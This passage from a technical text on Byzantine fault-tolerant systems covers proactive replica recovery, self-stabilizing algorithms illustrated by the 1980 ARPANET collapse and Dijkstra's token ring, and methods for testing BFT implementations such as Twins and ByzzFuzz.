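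Entropy can be misleading on its own. A network with 40% of its votes on one program and 1% on each of 60 others has an entropy of about 4.5 bits, which is higher than that of eight equal replicas running different programs. But a bug in the largest program would affect 40% of the votes, more than a Byzantine protocol can survive, while a bug in one of the eight would affect only 12.5%.

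## Repairing compromised replicas while the service runs

If replicas have no flaws in common, a patient attacker can still break into them one at a time. A PBFT service with four replicas survives one fault over its whole life. If each break-in takes a month, the attacker controls two replicas after two months and the guarantee no longer holds. With ten replicas, which survive three faults, the guarantee holds for only four months.

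Repairing replicas only when they misbehave is not enough. Rodrigues and Liskov, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*, describe a "lying in wait" attack, in which corrupted replicas behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of them, then all destroy their data. The 2002 version of PBFT therefore uses proactive recovery, which restarts and repairs every replica on a schedule, including those that no one suspects.

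### What happens in a recovery

An attacker who controls a replica could disable any repair program that runs as ordinary software. Castro and Liskov therefore assume that each machine has some hardware that nobody can tamper with remotely:

- A watchdog timer interrupts the machine at fixed intervals and starts a small recovery program.
- Read-only memory holds that program and the other replicas' public keys.
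- A secure coprocessor, which is a separate chip, signs messages without revealing the replica's private key. It adds a counter value to each signature so that nobody can reuse an old message.

Most replicas that restart will be healthy, and recovery must not harm them. If a healthy replica lost its data, the recovery itself could cause one fault too many. A recovering replica therefore keeps its data and returns to work soon after restarting, under rules that limit the damage if the data is corrupt. Suppose replica 2 of four is due for recovery:

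1. **Restart.** If replica 2 is the primary, it first asks for a view change, so that the others don't have to wait for a timeout. The recovery program saves the replica's data and message log, restarts the machine and checks its code against a digest in the read-only memory. If the code is corrupt, the program fetches a clean copy from the other replicas.

2. **Change the keys.** An attacker who controlled replica 2 knows its shared keys and could use them to send it messages in other replicas' names. Replica 2 issues new keys in a message signed by the coprocessor, and rejects any later message that uses the old ones.

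3. **Set a limit.** Replica 2 asks the others for the number of their latest checkpoint. Replicas 0 and 1 report 1,280, while replica 3, which is faulty, reports a million. Replica 2 ignores the million because no other replica's report supports it. It adds the log size, 256, to 1,280, and sends no messages about requests above 1,536 until it has a correct checkpoint at that number or later.

4. **Announce the recovery.** Replica 2 sends a recovery request, which goes through the usual three phases and becomes, say, number 1,310. When the other replicas execute it, they also issue new keys, so an attacker with the old ones can no longer impersonate replica 2. They reject recovery requests that come too soon after the last one, because an attacker could otherwise keep them busy with these.

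5. **Repair the data.** Replica 2 compares digests of its data with those of the other replicas and downloads any pages that are corrupt or out of date. Its recovery is complete when it has a stable checkpoint at 1,536 or later. No forged message that the others might have accepted can have a higher number than that. If clients are idle, the primary issues null requests to reach that number.

### The window of vulnerability

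Without recovery, PBFT's guarantee allows f faults over the system's whole life. With recovery, it allows any number, as long as no more than f replicas fail within any period of length Tv, the window of vulnerability:

Tv = 2Tk + Tr

Tr is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery, and Tk is the longest time between key changes.

Key changes matter because a replica may take a long time, say an hour, to collect three votes. In that hour, an attacker could take over replica 1 and send a false vote, lose control when replica 1 recovers, and then do the same with replica 3. Two of the three votes would then be false, even though only one replica was faulty at any time. To prevent this, replicas discard incomplete sets of votes whenever they change keys. The formula contains 2Tk because, during a view change, a replica may accept an older message if enough others vouch for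 it.

Castro and Liskov tested recovery on their replicated file server, changing keys every 15 seconds:

| Size of file system | Restart time | Longest recovery | Time between recoveries | Window | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 30 s | 43 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 144 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |

With a four-minute window, an attacker could take over a different replica every five minutes for a year without causing a wrong answer, but taking over two within four minutes could break the system.

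The four replicas recover one at a time, so the interval between a replica's recoveries must be at least four times the length of one recovery. With 1 GB of data, a recovery took 144 seconds, including 107 to check and repair the data, so services with more data would have longer windows. Castro and Liskov suggest keeping a write-protected copy of the data and updating it daily, so that a recovering replica has to check only the pages that have changed since the last update.

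These tests simulated restarts by pausing the replicas for 1 or 30 seconds, and they simulated the protected hardware in software. The results are good evidence about the protocol's speed, but they don't show that the hardware would resist an attacker.

### Extra replicas for recovery

A replica cannot vote while it restarts. If one of four replicas is restarting and another is faulty and silent, only two remain, which is one short of a quorum. The service gives no wrong answers, but it stops until the restart is over.

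Sousa, Bessani and colleagues avoid these interruptions in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* by requiring n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1 replicas, where k is the largest number that recover at once. Unlike in the earlier quorum calculation, the k recovering replicas can be silent as well as the f faulty ones, so a quorum has at most n − f − k members, and two quorums may share as few as n − 2f − 2k. This overlap must still be larger than f, so n must be larger than 3f + 2k.

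With f = 1 and k = 1, the system needs six replicas and quorums of four. Any two quorums share at least two members, one of which must be correct. With five replicas, quorums could have only three members, and two quorums might share only the faulty replica.

Recovering more replicas at once shortens the recovery cycle but requires more machines. If each recovery takes 2.5 minutes, a full cycle takes 15 minutes for six replicas recovering one at a time and 10 minutes for eight recovering two at a time.

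Sousa and colleagues also allow replicas to trigger one another's recovery early. If f + 1 replicas report that they have detected a fault in another replica, at least one of them is correct, so the accused replica restarts immediately. If they only suspect it, perhaps because it is slow, it waits for a reserved time slot, since restarting too many healthy replicas at once would stop the service. The reserved slots make the regular cycle longer. In an example with four replicas, each taking 2.5 minutes to recover, they double it from 10 minutes to 20. This gives an attacker who stays hidden more time, but the system can remove an obvious one much sooner. (Four replicas are enough in this example because the service is a firewall in which trusted components count the votes.)

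### When recovery comes late

PBFT without recovery is safe however slow the network is, but scheduled recovery makes its safety depend on timing, because delays give an attacker more time to accumulate compromised replicas. *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) argues that a fully asynchronous system cannot guarantee that recovery happens in time to keep the number of faulty replicas at or below f. An attacker might, for example, delay a compromised replica's recovery by slowing its clock. *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2005) describes such an attack on CODEX, a service for storing and distributing secrets, in which the attacker slows the servers' clocks and cuts the links between them.

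The watchdog timer in Castro and Liskov's design is a partial answer, because it starts recovery on time even if an attacker controls the replica's software. But the replica needs messages from other replicas to finish recovering, and Castro and Liskov concede that they can't limit the window if an attacker floods the network. They suggest that replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. The administrator can then block clients' requests while the replicas finish recovering over a private network. This interrupts the service, but an attacker who can block recovery could interrupt it anyway by blocking requests.

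Sousa, Neves and colleagues instead propose a separate trusted subsystem for recovery, with reliable clocks and, where replicas must coordinate, an isolated network. The rest of the system can remain asynchronous. Suppose recovery rounds start at most 10 minutes apart, replicas start each round within a minute of one another, and recovery then takes at most 3 minutes. A captured replica is recovered within 14 minutes, so the system is safe if taking over f + 1 replicas always takes longer than that. Engineers can only guess how fast an attacker can work.

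### Restarting with the same flaw

Rodrigues and Liskov use the term "attack window" for the time an attack needs to compromise more than f replicas. Recovery can stop an attack only if the window of vulnerability is shorter than the attack window. No recovery schedule is fast enough against a bug that all replicas share, because an attacker can exploit it on all of them at once. Restarting a replica with the same code also leaves the bug in place, so the attacker can break in again as soon as the replica is running.

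The remedy is to vary the software at each restart. The firewall of Sousa and colleagues can load a different operating system each time. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes Spire, a control system for power grids that restarts each replica with a newly randomized version of its program. An exploit for the old version is very unlikely to work on the new one.

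In 2018 Babay and colleagues ran Spire for six days in a power plant that no longer generated electricity but was still connected to the grid. They used six replicas, enough to tolerate one faulty replica while another recovered, and Spire controlled real circuit breakers without disturbing the plant's other systems. The year before, expert hackers had failed to disrupt Spire even with full control of one replica, but that version had four replicas and no automatic recovery. So neither test showed how well recovery works against a skilled attacker.

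### Removing and replacing members

Restarting cannot repair a dead machine, or one in which an intruder has replaced the disk that holds the clean code. Rodrigues and Liskov argue that the system must replace such a machine, because only removing it at best turns a Byzantine fault into a crash. The new machine copies the service's data from the existing replicas and must finish before more than f of them are faulty.

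Rodrigues and Liskov propose a monitoring service that regularly sends each replica a random number. The replica's coprocessor signs a reply containing that number and digests of the running code and the clean copy on disk. If the clean copy is wrong, the service replaces the replica immediately. If no valid reply arrives, the service replaces the replica only after many attempts have failed over a long period, because the replica may be healthy but under a flooding attack.

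Removing replicas too quickly would also help an attacker who delays correct replicas to get them expelled, as in the attack on earlier systems. If two of seven replicas are faulty and the group expels three correct ones, two of the remaining four are faulty, but a group of four can tolerate only one faulty replica. PBFT can wait because, as Castro and Liskov point out, it never has to expel a replica to make progress.

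The replicas must also agree on exactly when the membership changes. Suppose E replaces D in a group of A, B, C and D, where A is faulty. B and E have switched to the new group, but C and D haven't. A can vote for request X with C and D, forming a quorum of the old group, and for a conflicting request Y with B and E, forming a quorum of the new one. Both requests get three votes, even though only one replica is faulty.

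The replicas can solve this by treating the change as an ordinary request. The old group might agree that request 2,000 replaces D with E from request 2,500 onwards. Every correct replica then counts the old group's votes on requests up to 2,499 and the new group's votes on later ones. The gap is necessary because PBFT replicas vote on many requests at once, so some may already have voted on request 2,001 when they execute request 2,000.

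A replica's keys remain dangerous after the replica is removed. Castro and Liskov criticize earlier systems that kept relying on removed replicas' signatures, because an attacker who had controlled such a replica could still impersonate it. Suppose a service that uses signatures has replaced all four of its original replicas, and an attacker finds two of their keys on discarded disks. A client that has been offline since before the first replacement will accept any result signed with both keys. With three of the original keys, the attacker can forge a quorum's approval of a false list of new members.

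Deleting a departing replica's key helps only if no attacker has already copied it. A secure coprocessor prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the machine can still have the coprocessor sign messages in advance and use them later. Each vote should therefore include the number of the membership it belongs to, so that replicas can reject votes from former members. A client that returns after a long absence needs the current list of members from someone it trusts, such as the service's administrator, before it accepts any results.

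## Recovering when the state of every component may be corrupt

A replica that restarts on a schedule repairs its data by comparing it with data from other replicas, which works only while enough of them hold good data. On 27 October 1980, nearly every computer that ran the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, held bad data and kept sending it to its neighbours. The network was unusable for several hours, and restarting individual machines did not help.

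*Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traces the collapse to one status report. The ARPANET's switching computers, called IMPs, each reported the delays on their lines at least once a minute, and every IMP passed new reports on to its neighbours. Each report carried a sequence number, which ran from 0 to 63 and then returned to 0. An IMP accepted a report only if its number was later than the last one it had accepted from the same source. A number counted as later if it was fewer than 32 steps ahead. If the two were exactly 32 steps apart, the larger counted as later.

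A report from IMP 50 got into the network under three numbers: 44, 40 and 8. In binary these are 101100, 101000 and 001000, so faulty hardware had probably dropped one bit and then another. Each number counted as later than one of the others. 44 is 4 steps ahead of 40, 40 is exactly 32 steps from 8 and counts as later because it is larger, and 8 is 28 steps ahead of 44 after the numbering wraps around. The IMPs therefore kept accepting the three reports in rotation and passing them on. This used most of their processor time and memory, and they could not keep the lines between them working. The reports carried checksums, but an IMP resending a report rebuilt it from a table in memory, which it did not check every time.

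IMP 50 was already off the network. Engineers restarted several IMPs in their own building, and these worked until they rejoined the network and received the same three reports from their neighbours. Within an hour the engineers had a patch that made every IMP ignore IMP 50. Installing it took several more hours because they could reach most of the machines only through the network. According to Rosen, restarting all the IMPs at once would have fixed the problem immediately. The engineers also decided to change the rule so that 40 would no longer count as later than 8. That would break this cycle, but other sets of numbers, such as 0, 22 and 44, would still form one.

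### Convergence and closure

The IMPs that kept the reports circulating were following their program correctly, but the program could not get them out of the state they were in. *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (Dijkstra, 1974) had already described the property they lacked, self-stabilization. A self-stabilizing system always reaches a legitimate state, as defined by its designer, after a finite number of steps, whatever state it starts in.

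The property has two parts, which *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Multivalued Consensus* (Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller, 2023) calls convergence and closure, following Arora and Gouda. Convergence means the system reaches a legitimate state once the faults stop. Closure means it then stays in legitimate states until the next fault. The ARPANET's routing program had kept the network in good states for a year and a half, but it could not return the network to a good state from a bad one.

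Byzantine fault tolerance handles up to f components that misbehave forever, as long as the others start with correct and consistent state. A self-stabilizing system can recover even when every component's state is corrupt, but only if all components follow their program from then on. The corruption can come from any transient fault, meaning any temporary violation of the design's assumptions, including a period with more than f faulty components. If two of four PBFT replicas are faulty for one minute, the protocol no longer guarantees anything, even after both start following it again.

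The program and constants such as n and f must survive the fault. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (Lenzen and Loss, 2026) suggests storing the code in more resilient, non-volatile memory.

### Dijkstra's ring

Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines that take turns using a shared resource, such as a communication channel. A machine may use the resource while it holds a token, and a state is legitimate if the ring has exactly one token. Each machine can read only its own value and its left-hand neighbour's, so none can count the tokens.

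The machines have numbers from 0 to N. Machine i stores a value x[i] between 0 and K − 1, where K is larger than N. There are two rules:

- **Machine 0** has a token if x[0] = x[N]. When it moves, it sets x[0] to (x[0] + 1) mod K.
- **Every other machine i** has a token if x[i] ≠ x[i − 1]. When it moves, it copies x[i − 1].

Only a machine with a token can move, and the machines move one at a time in any order. Suppose four machines use the values 0 to 3. If a fault leaves them holding 0, 2, 1 and 0, all four have a token.

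| Machine that moves | Values of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

From here machine 1 copies the 3 and the token passes to machine 2, then to machine 3, then back to machine 0.

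This always works, for reasons that Dijkstra (1973), in *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control*, and Hoepman (1999), in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N*, set out in slightly different ways:

1. There is always at least one token. If machines 1 to N have none, all the values are equal, so machine 0 has one.
2. The number of tokens never rises. A machine that moves loses its token and can give one only to its right-hand neighbour. This proves closure, because a single token can only travel round the ring.
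3. Machine 0 moves again and again. Until it does, every other move either pushes a token to the right or removes it, and this can happen only a limited number of times.
4. The other N machines hold at most N different values, so at least one of the K values is missing among them. They only copy, so none of them can hold the missing value before machine 0 does. Machine 0 counts upwards and eventually reaches it.
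5. Machine 0 can't move again until machine N holds the new value too. The value can get there only if every machine in between copies it. All the machines then hold the same value, and only machine 0 has a token.

The missing value in the table is 3. Machine 0 reaches it on its third move, and the extra tokens are gone two moves later. Hoepman proved that even three values are enough for four machines.

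One machine in the four-machine ring has to follow a different rule from the rest. If all four ran the same program and opposite machines started with the same values, some orders of moves could keep each pair's values equal forever, and the ring would never settle on one token.

### When one machine never stops misbehaving

Suppose the ring has settled, all four machines hold 3, and machine 2 is Byzantine. Machine 0 has the only token. Machine 2 changes its value to 0, so machine 3 differs from its neighbour and has a token as well. Once machine 3 has copied the 0, machine 2 can change its value again. It can also keep the token forever by never copying. The proof fails because it assumed that every machine except machine 0 changes its value only by copying its neighbour's.

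Voting can contain a faulty machine, but the usual voting protocols need the correct components to start together. In the generals problem, a lieutenant must know which round he is in to interpret a report. After a fault has corrupted every component's memory, one component may be in round 1 and another in round 3. They could use a Byzantine agreement protocol to choose a common round number, but they would first have to agree on when to start it. Daliot and Dolev point out in *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Agreement* (2009) that existing tools for containing Byzantine faults assume the synchronization that has been lost.

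### Agreeing on a clock

Shlomi Dolev and Jennifer Welch showed that components can synchronize their clocks from any starting state as long as n is larger than 3f. Their algorithms were too slow for large systems because the expected time to synchronize grew exponentially with the number of components. *Fast Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Tolerant Digital Clock Synchronization* (Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch, 2008) reduced the expected time to a constant.

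Their algorithm assumes that all components receive a common signal, called a beat, and that messages sent on one beat arrive before the next. In its simplest form the clock only alternates between 0 and 1, and a component that is unsure holds a blank. On every beat, each component does the following:

1. Send your clock value to everyone.
2. Get a random bit from a common coin, which has a fixed chance of giving all correct components the same bit.
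3. Count every blank you received as the coin's value.
4. If at least n − f of the values are the same, set your clock to the opposite value. Otherwise set it to blank.

Suppose A, B and C are correct, D is faulty, and a fault has left the clocks of A, B and C at 0, 1 and blank. The coin shows 0, so C's blank counts as 0. D sends 0 to A but 1 to B and C. A has three 0s and sets its clock to 1, while B and C each have two 0s and two 1s and set their clocks to blank. On the next beat the coin shows 1, so both blanks count as 1. All three correct components now have at least three 1s, whatever D sends, and they all set their clocks to 0.

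D can't make one component count three 0s and another three 1s on the same beat, because at least two of the four senders would have to equivocate. After a beat when everyone sees the same coin, the correct components therefore hold only blanks and copies of one value. They synchronize on the next beat if the coin matches that value. D can't prevent a match, because the clock values are fixed before anyone can predict the coin. With a perfect coin, each attempt has at least an even chance of success, so the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand. Once the clocks match, each correct component always receives three matching values, so D can no longer make the clocks differ.

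The coin has to recover from the fault too. The components start a new run of a coin-flipping protocol on every beat, so several runs are always in progress at different stages. If a run takes five beats, every run the fault damaged is over after five beats. Lenzen and Loss add that the coin can't depend on secrets handed out in advance, because a transient fault could have revealed them.

Two of these clocks together count from 0 to 3 if the second advances only on beats when the first shows 0. Ben-Or and colleagues use the combined clock to time a four-step agreement on a counter of any size.

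Without a common beat, the components must first produce regular pulses. The best deterministic methods take time proportional to f. Rybicki (2026) proved in *Self-stabilising approximate clock synchronisation requires linear time* that no deterministic method can do fundamentally better, even if faulty components only crash, every clock runs at exactly the right speed, and the clocks need to agree only approximately. Components that start with clean memories can synchronize approximately in a time that does not depend on f, so the delay comes from having to recover from any state. Dolev, Függer and colleagues (2012) accommodated this delay in a hardware clock for critical systems by using slow, self-stabilizing pulses to support a fast, accurate clock that could not recover alone.

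Lenzen and Loss describe an algorithm for round counters whose recovery time depends on how many components are actually faulty, rather than on the maximum the design allows. Suppose a system of 301 components can tolerate 100 faulty ones, and transient faults scramble an average of nine components per round. If each component takes more than 100 rounds to recover, nearly all of them will be out of step at once, but if each takes five, only about 45 will be.

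### Agreement and replication

Once components share a clock, they can start a fresh run of an ordinary agreement protocol at set times. Daliot and Dolev's protocol needs no shared clock, only a bound on message delays. When a commander sends an order, the components first agree on roughly when it was sent, each measuring by its own timer, and count the protocol's rounds from then. Because no component can detect when the period of faults has ended, they all continually erase messages older than the longest possible run, so corrupt entries eventually disappear. Daliot and Dolev cite a proof that, without a bound on delays, no algorithm can combine self-stabilization with tolerance of even crash faults.

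Duvignau and colleagues adapted an asynchronous protocol in which components choose among many values. The original protocol first makes a yes-or-no decision on whether some value has enough support, then waits for copies of that value. If a memory fault changes a stored "no" to "yes", a component waits forever for messages that no component sent. The adapted protocol always finishes, although its first decision after a fault may be wrong. The components then clear the memory they used for that decision before reusing it, and from then on their decisions are safe. Clearing still needs synchrony, but one clearing can serve a batch of decisions.

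These designs assume that transient faults eventually stop. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) allows them to continue. Its main example is a price oracle, a service that supplies market prices to programs on a blockchain. With 13 replicas, the oracle tolerates four that are Byzantine and, in every agreement, two more whose memory a fault has just corrupted. The replicas agree on a list of everyone's proposed prices and take the median, which stays within the range of the sound prices even if six of the 13 are bad. The design relies on an outside source for its pulses and their numbers, which limits how much of the system can recover by itself.

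All the algorithms in this table need n to be larger than 3f.

| Algorithm | Task | Timing assumption | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolev and Welch | Clocks | Common beat or bounded delay | Exponential on average |
| Ben-Or and colleagues | Clocks | Common beat | Constant on average |
| Lenzen and Loss | Round counters | Synchronous rounds | Proportional to one plus the actual number of faults |
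| Daliot and Dolev | Agreement on an order | Bounded delay | Proportional to the actual number of faults |
| Duvignau and colleagues | Choosing among many values | Asynchronous, except when clearing memory | Proportional to f |

### Counters that can run out

Most replication protocols label requests and views with increasing numbers and treat higher numbers as newer. In normal use, a 64-bit counter would last more than 500 years even at a billion requests per second. But a transient fault can set it to its largest value. The replicas then have no higher number for the next request, and if they go back to 0, old messages look newer than new ones. PBFT's water marks stop a faulty primary from using up the numbers, but they don't help if a fault has corrupted the water marks themselves.

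Letting sequence numbers wrap around, as the ARPANET did, is safe only if old messages disappear before their numbers are reused. An IMP could send at most a dozen reports per minute, so it took over five minutes to use all 64 numbers, and a report normally crossed the network in about a tenth of a second. But the dropped bits produced three numbers that could never have circulated together in normal operation.

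Dijkstra's ring avoids the problem because its machines never compare values by size. As he observed, numbers on a circle have no maximum or minimum, but a machine can always check whether two of them are equal. Ben-Or and colleagues reuse the numbers that label their coin-flipping runs, which is safe because only a few runs are in progress at once and no message stays in the network for more than a beat. For a network without such a bound, *Self-Stabilizing Paxos* (Blanchard, Dolev and colleagues, 2013) guarantees only that the replicated service will eventually work correctly for long enough for any practical purpose, not forever.

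### What recovery does not restore

A self-stabilizing system can do harm before it converges. After the third move in the ring example, machines 0, 1 and 3 all had tokens and could have used the channel at the same time. A replicated bank in a similar state could pay both Alice and Bob from an account that held enough for only one of them, and bringing its replicas back into agreement would not reverse either payment.

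The components also cannot confirm that they have recovered, because the fault could have set any flag that means "recovery complete". For the same reason, self-stabilizing algorithms can never stop, since a fault could put a component in the same state as one that had finished its work. An operator can use the algorithm's time bound to estimate when the system should be sound, but only if they know when the last fault occurred.

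If a fault overwrites data on every replica, the replicas cannot recover it from their own memories. They can converge on a common account balance, for example, but cannot tell what the balance used to be. The correct figure has to come from somewhere the fault did not reach, such as a backup. Dolev, Hendin and colleagues mention a method that rebuilds damaged blockchain records from information in users' wallets.

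For many systems, a complete restart is a reasonable alternative to self-stabilization. A company that runs four replicas in its own data centres can stop them all, restore a backup, which it needs anyway, and start them together. It must not depend on the failed system to deliver the repair. After the ARPANET collapse, Rosen proposed an alarm that would put an overloaded IMP into a mode where engineers could reload it remotely. Self-stabilization is worth its extra complexity when nobody can restart everything at once, either because the components belong to many owners or because the system cannot stop for repairs.

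## Testing whether an implementation tolerates the faults it claims to

The guarantees described so far hold only if the protocol is correct and the program implements it faithfully. Most published protocols come with a proof and a benchmark, but proofs can contain mistakes, and benchmarks usually measure a system with no faults.

### Mistakes in published protocols

Zyzzyva, a faster relative of PBFT, won a best-paper award in 2007, and researchers built other systems on it. *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Abraham, Gueta and colleagues, 2017) showed that one faulty replica out of four could break Zyzzyva's safety.

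In Zyzzyva, replicas execute a request as soon as the primary gives it a number, then reply directly to the client. If all 3f + 1 replies match, the request is final. If only 2f + 1 match, the client combines them into a certificate and sends it to the replicas, and the request is final once 2f + 1 of them acknowledge it. After a view change, the new primary collects reports from 2f + 1 replicas. It keeps a request that has a certificate. If there is none, it keeps a request that f + 1 replicas report.

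Suppose replica 0 is faulty. Request X pays Alice, request Y pays Bob, and both are candidates for number 1.

1. **View 0.** Replica 0 is the primary. It sends X to replicas 1 and 2 but Y to replica 3. The client that sent X gets matching replies from replicas 0, 1 and 2 and makes a certificate, but the certificate reaches only replica 0.
2. **View 1.** Replica 1 takes over and collects reports from itself and replicas 0 and 3. Replica 1 reports X and replica 3 reports Y. Replica 0 hides the certificate and also reports Y. With two reports for Y, replica 1 gives it number 1. All four replicas execute Y, undoing X where necessary, and their four matching replies make Y final.
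3. **View 2.** Replica 2 takes over and collects reports from itself and replicas 0 and 3. Replicas 2 and 3 report Y, but replica 0 now produces the old certificate for X. Replica 2 has to prefer the certificate, so it gives number 1 to X. The replicas undo Y and execute X, which becomes final as well.

The certificate was genuine but out of date. A new PBFT primary uses the evidence from the latest view, whereas Zyzzyva's rule does not compare views. The two rules conflict only if a primary has equivocated, so tests with well-behaved replicas would not have revealed the error.

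Abraham and colleagues also found an error in one version of FaB, an older fast protocol. A new leader can receive a certificate for value A together with two reports of value B. The certificate rules out B and the reports rule out A, so the leader can't propose anything and the system gets stuck, which violates liveness but not safety. FaB's published proof included a lemma that a leader can always propose a value, but the argument for it was wrong. Some of the protocols' original designers contributed to the 2017 note. A follow-up by Abraham, Gueta and Malkhi (2018) presented repaired protocols.

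### Benchmarks without faults

In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (2009), Clement, Wong and colleagues measured how much damage a single faulty participant could do. The five researchers, four of whom had helped design Zyzzyva, ran several prototypes and their own new protocol, Aardvark, on the same cluster. The table gives throughput in requests per second.

| Protocol | No faults | Faulty client | Primary delays messages by 10 ms | Primary delays messages by 100 ms | One replica floods the others |
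|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | 4,853 | 1,097 | 251 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | 5,029 | Crashed | 0 |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 | – | – | 19,275 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 37,340 | 37,903 | 11,706 |

(Q/U has no primary. Its clients in the second test were all correct, but they sent conflicting requests.)

The faulty client sends PBFT and Zyzzyva requests whose MACs are valid only for the primary. Rejecting these requests is disruptive because the primary has already numbered them by the time the backups find they can't verify them. PBFT's specification calls for a view change, after which the client can send more such requests. In theory, other clients make some progress between view changes. In the test, the PBFT prototype kept changing views and the experiment never finished. Zyzzyva's prototype did not fully implement the procedure for this case. The zeros therefore partly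 reflect unfinished programs, but those programs also produced the high fault-free figures.

A faulty primary can slow the system while working just fast enough to avoid a timeout. By delaying each proposal by 100 ms, a primary cut PBFT's throughput by 98% and still remained primary. When a primary ordered one client's requests only after receiving them nine times, that client was limited to about one request per second, while each of the others got over 1,400. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) also warned that protocols can satisfy the standard definitions of safety and liveness and still become extremely slow under attack.

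Aardvark has three main defences:

- Clients sign their requests, so all correct replicas reach the same verdict. Because signatures are slow to check, each request also carries a MAC, and replicas check the signature only if the MAC is valid. If the MAC is valid but the signature is not, they ignore the sender for ten minutes.
- Replicas measure the primary's throughput. After a five-second grace period, it must reach 90% of the best throughput in the last n views. This requirement keeps rising until the primary misses it and the next one takes over. Replicas also replace a primary that repeatedly passes over a waiting client.
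- Each replica has separate network cards and message queues for clients and for every other replica, so a flood from one source can't crowd out the rest.

Without faults, Aardvark is 37% slower than PBFT, mostly because of the signatures. Regular view changes reduce throughput by only about 3%. The loss matters less when the service is slow. If each request takes 100 microseconds to execute, even doubling the time PBFT spends on agreement would lower throughput by only about 12%. Clement and colleagues chose the attacks themselves and kept the network healthy, so Aardvark could perform worse than these figures.

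### Writing down the claim

A tester should first write down the claimed n and f, the timing model and the validity rule, because otherwise it is hard to tell a bug from a violated assumption. If a late message makes two correct replicas decide differently, a partially synchronous protocol has a bug, but a synchronous one may have been run on a network that exceeds its assumed delay bound. A system that makes no progress has failed only if enough correct replicas could communicate promptly.

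Simple arithmetic can expose a flaw in an implementation's quorum size. *Beyond the Whitepaper* (Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin, 2024), which draws on experience building and auditing Byzantine fault-tolerant systems, gives the example of n = 105 replicas, of which at most f = 34 may be faulty. A quorum of n − f is 71, and any two such quorums share at least 37 members. A programmer who copies the formula 2f + 1 from a paper gets 69 instead. Two quorums of 69 may share only 33 members, all of which could be faulty. The two formulas give the same result only when n = 3f + 1.

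### Running one replica twice

Writing a Byzantine replica by hand takes work, and developers tend to test the attacks they already have in mind. *Twins* (Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by running two independent copies of a replica's ordinary program with the same identity and keys. If the test sends the copies different messages, they may propose different blocks or vote twice, which looks to the other replicas like a single replica equivocating. If only one copy acquires a lock, the other can also vote as if the replica had never acquired it.

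The test program then varies which replicas can communicate in each round and which one leads. Four replicas and one twin make five running programs, which can form two groups in 15 ways. If the grouping can change in each of seven rounds, there are 15⁷, or about 170 million, scenarios. Larger systems have too many scenarios to run, so testers must sample them.

The team built Twins for DiemBFT, the protocol behind a payment system that Facebook was developing. Twins could run 44 million scenarios a day and found no errors in DiemBFT. The team also planted errors to check that Twins could detect them. When they reduced the quorum from 2f + 1 to 2f, Twins exposed the mistake within 20 seconds. The twins ended up in separate groups, each large enough for a quorum, and the groups committed different blocks. Twins also found a new safety flaw in Fast-HotStuff, a published protocol, using four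 replicas and 11 rounds.

Bano and colleagues show that the Zyzzyva attack can be written as a Twins scenario and argue that Twins would find such flaws within minutes. This is plausible, but they wrote that scenario by hand and did not run the generator on Zyzzyva.

Because both twins run correct code, they never send malformed messages or claims without the required evidence. The generator drops and reorders messages but does not control how long they take, so it would not find Aardvark's slow primary.

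### Altering messages

*Randomized Testing of Byzantine Fault Tolerant Algorithms* (Winter, Buse and colleagues, 2023) presents ByzzFuzz, a tool that covers some of what Twins leaves out. It picks a few rounds at random and drops or alters the messages in them. The alterations are small, such as adding one to a round number or repeating an earlier proposal. A replica would probably discard a wildly wrong number at once, but a slightly wrong one can get past the first checks and reach the protocol's logic.

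ByzzFuzz found several bugs in a PBFT implementation from GitHub and a possible liveness violation in Tendermint. In Ripple, a payment network, it reproduced two known weaknesses and found a new bug in the production software, which the developers fixed. Small alterations exposed every protocol bug that arbitrary ones did, and some that arbitrary ones missed. But the method is random and injects only a few faults per run, so finding no bugs is weak evidence that an implementation can withstand an attack that needs a long, precise sequence of faults.

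Fuzzing in the broader sense feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Wong and colleagues used it on Diem's code and found many places where an input could crash the replica by reaching code that programmers had marked as unreachable. Fuzzing takes a lot of preparation because testers have to remove signature checks, timers and randomness. Finding one bug can take months.

These tools have been hard to compare because their designers tested them on different systems. Ozkan, who also worked on ByzzFuzz, helped develop ByzzBench to run the tools on the same protocols. *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (2026) refers readers to Twins, ByzzFuzz and ByzzBench for general Byzantine testing, and warns that its own tests with silent and equivocating nodes are not exhaustive.

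### Cutting the network and crashing replicas

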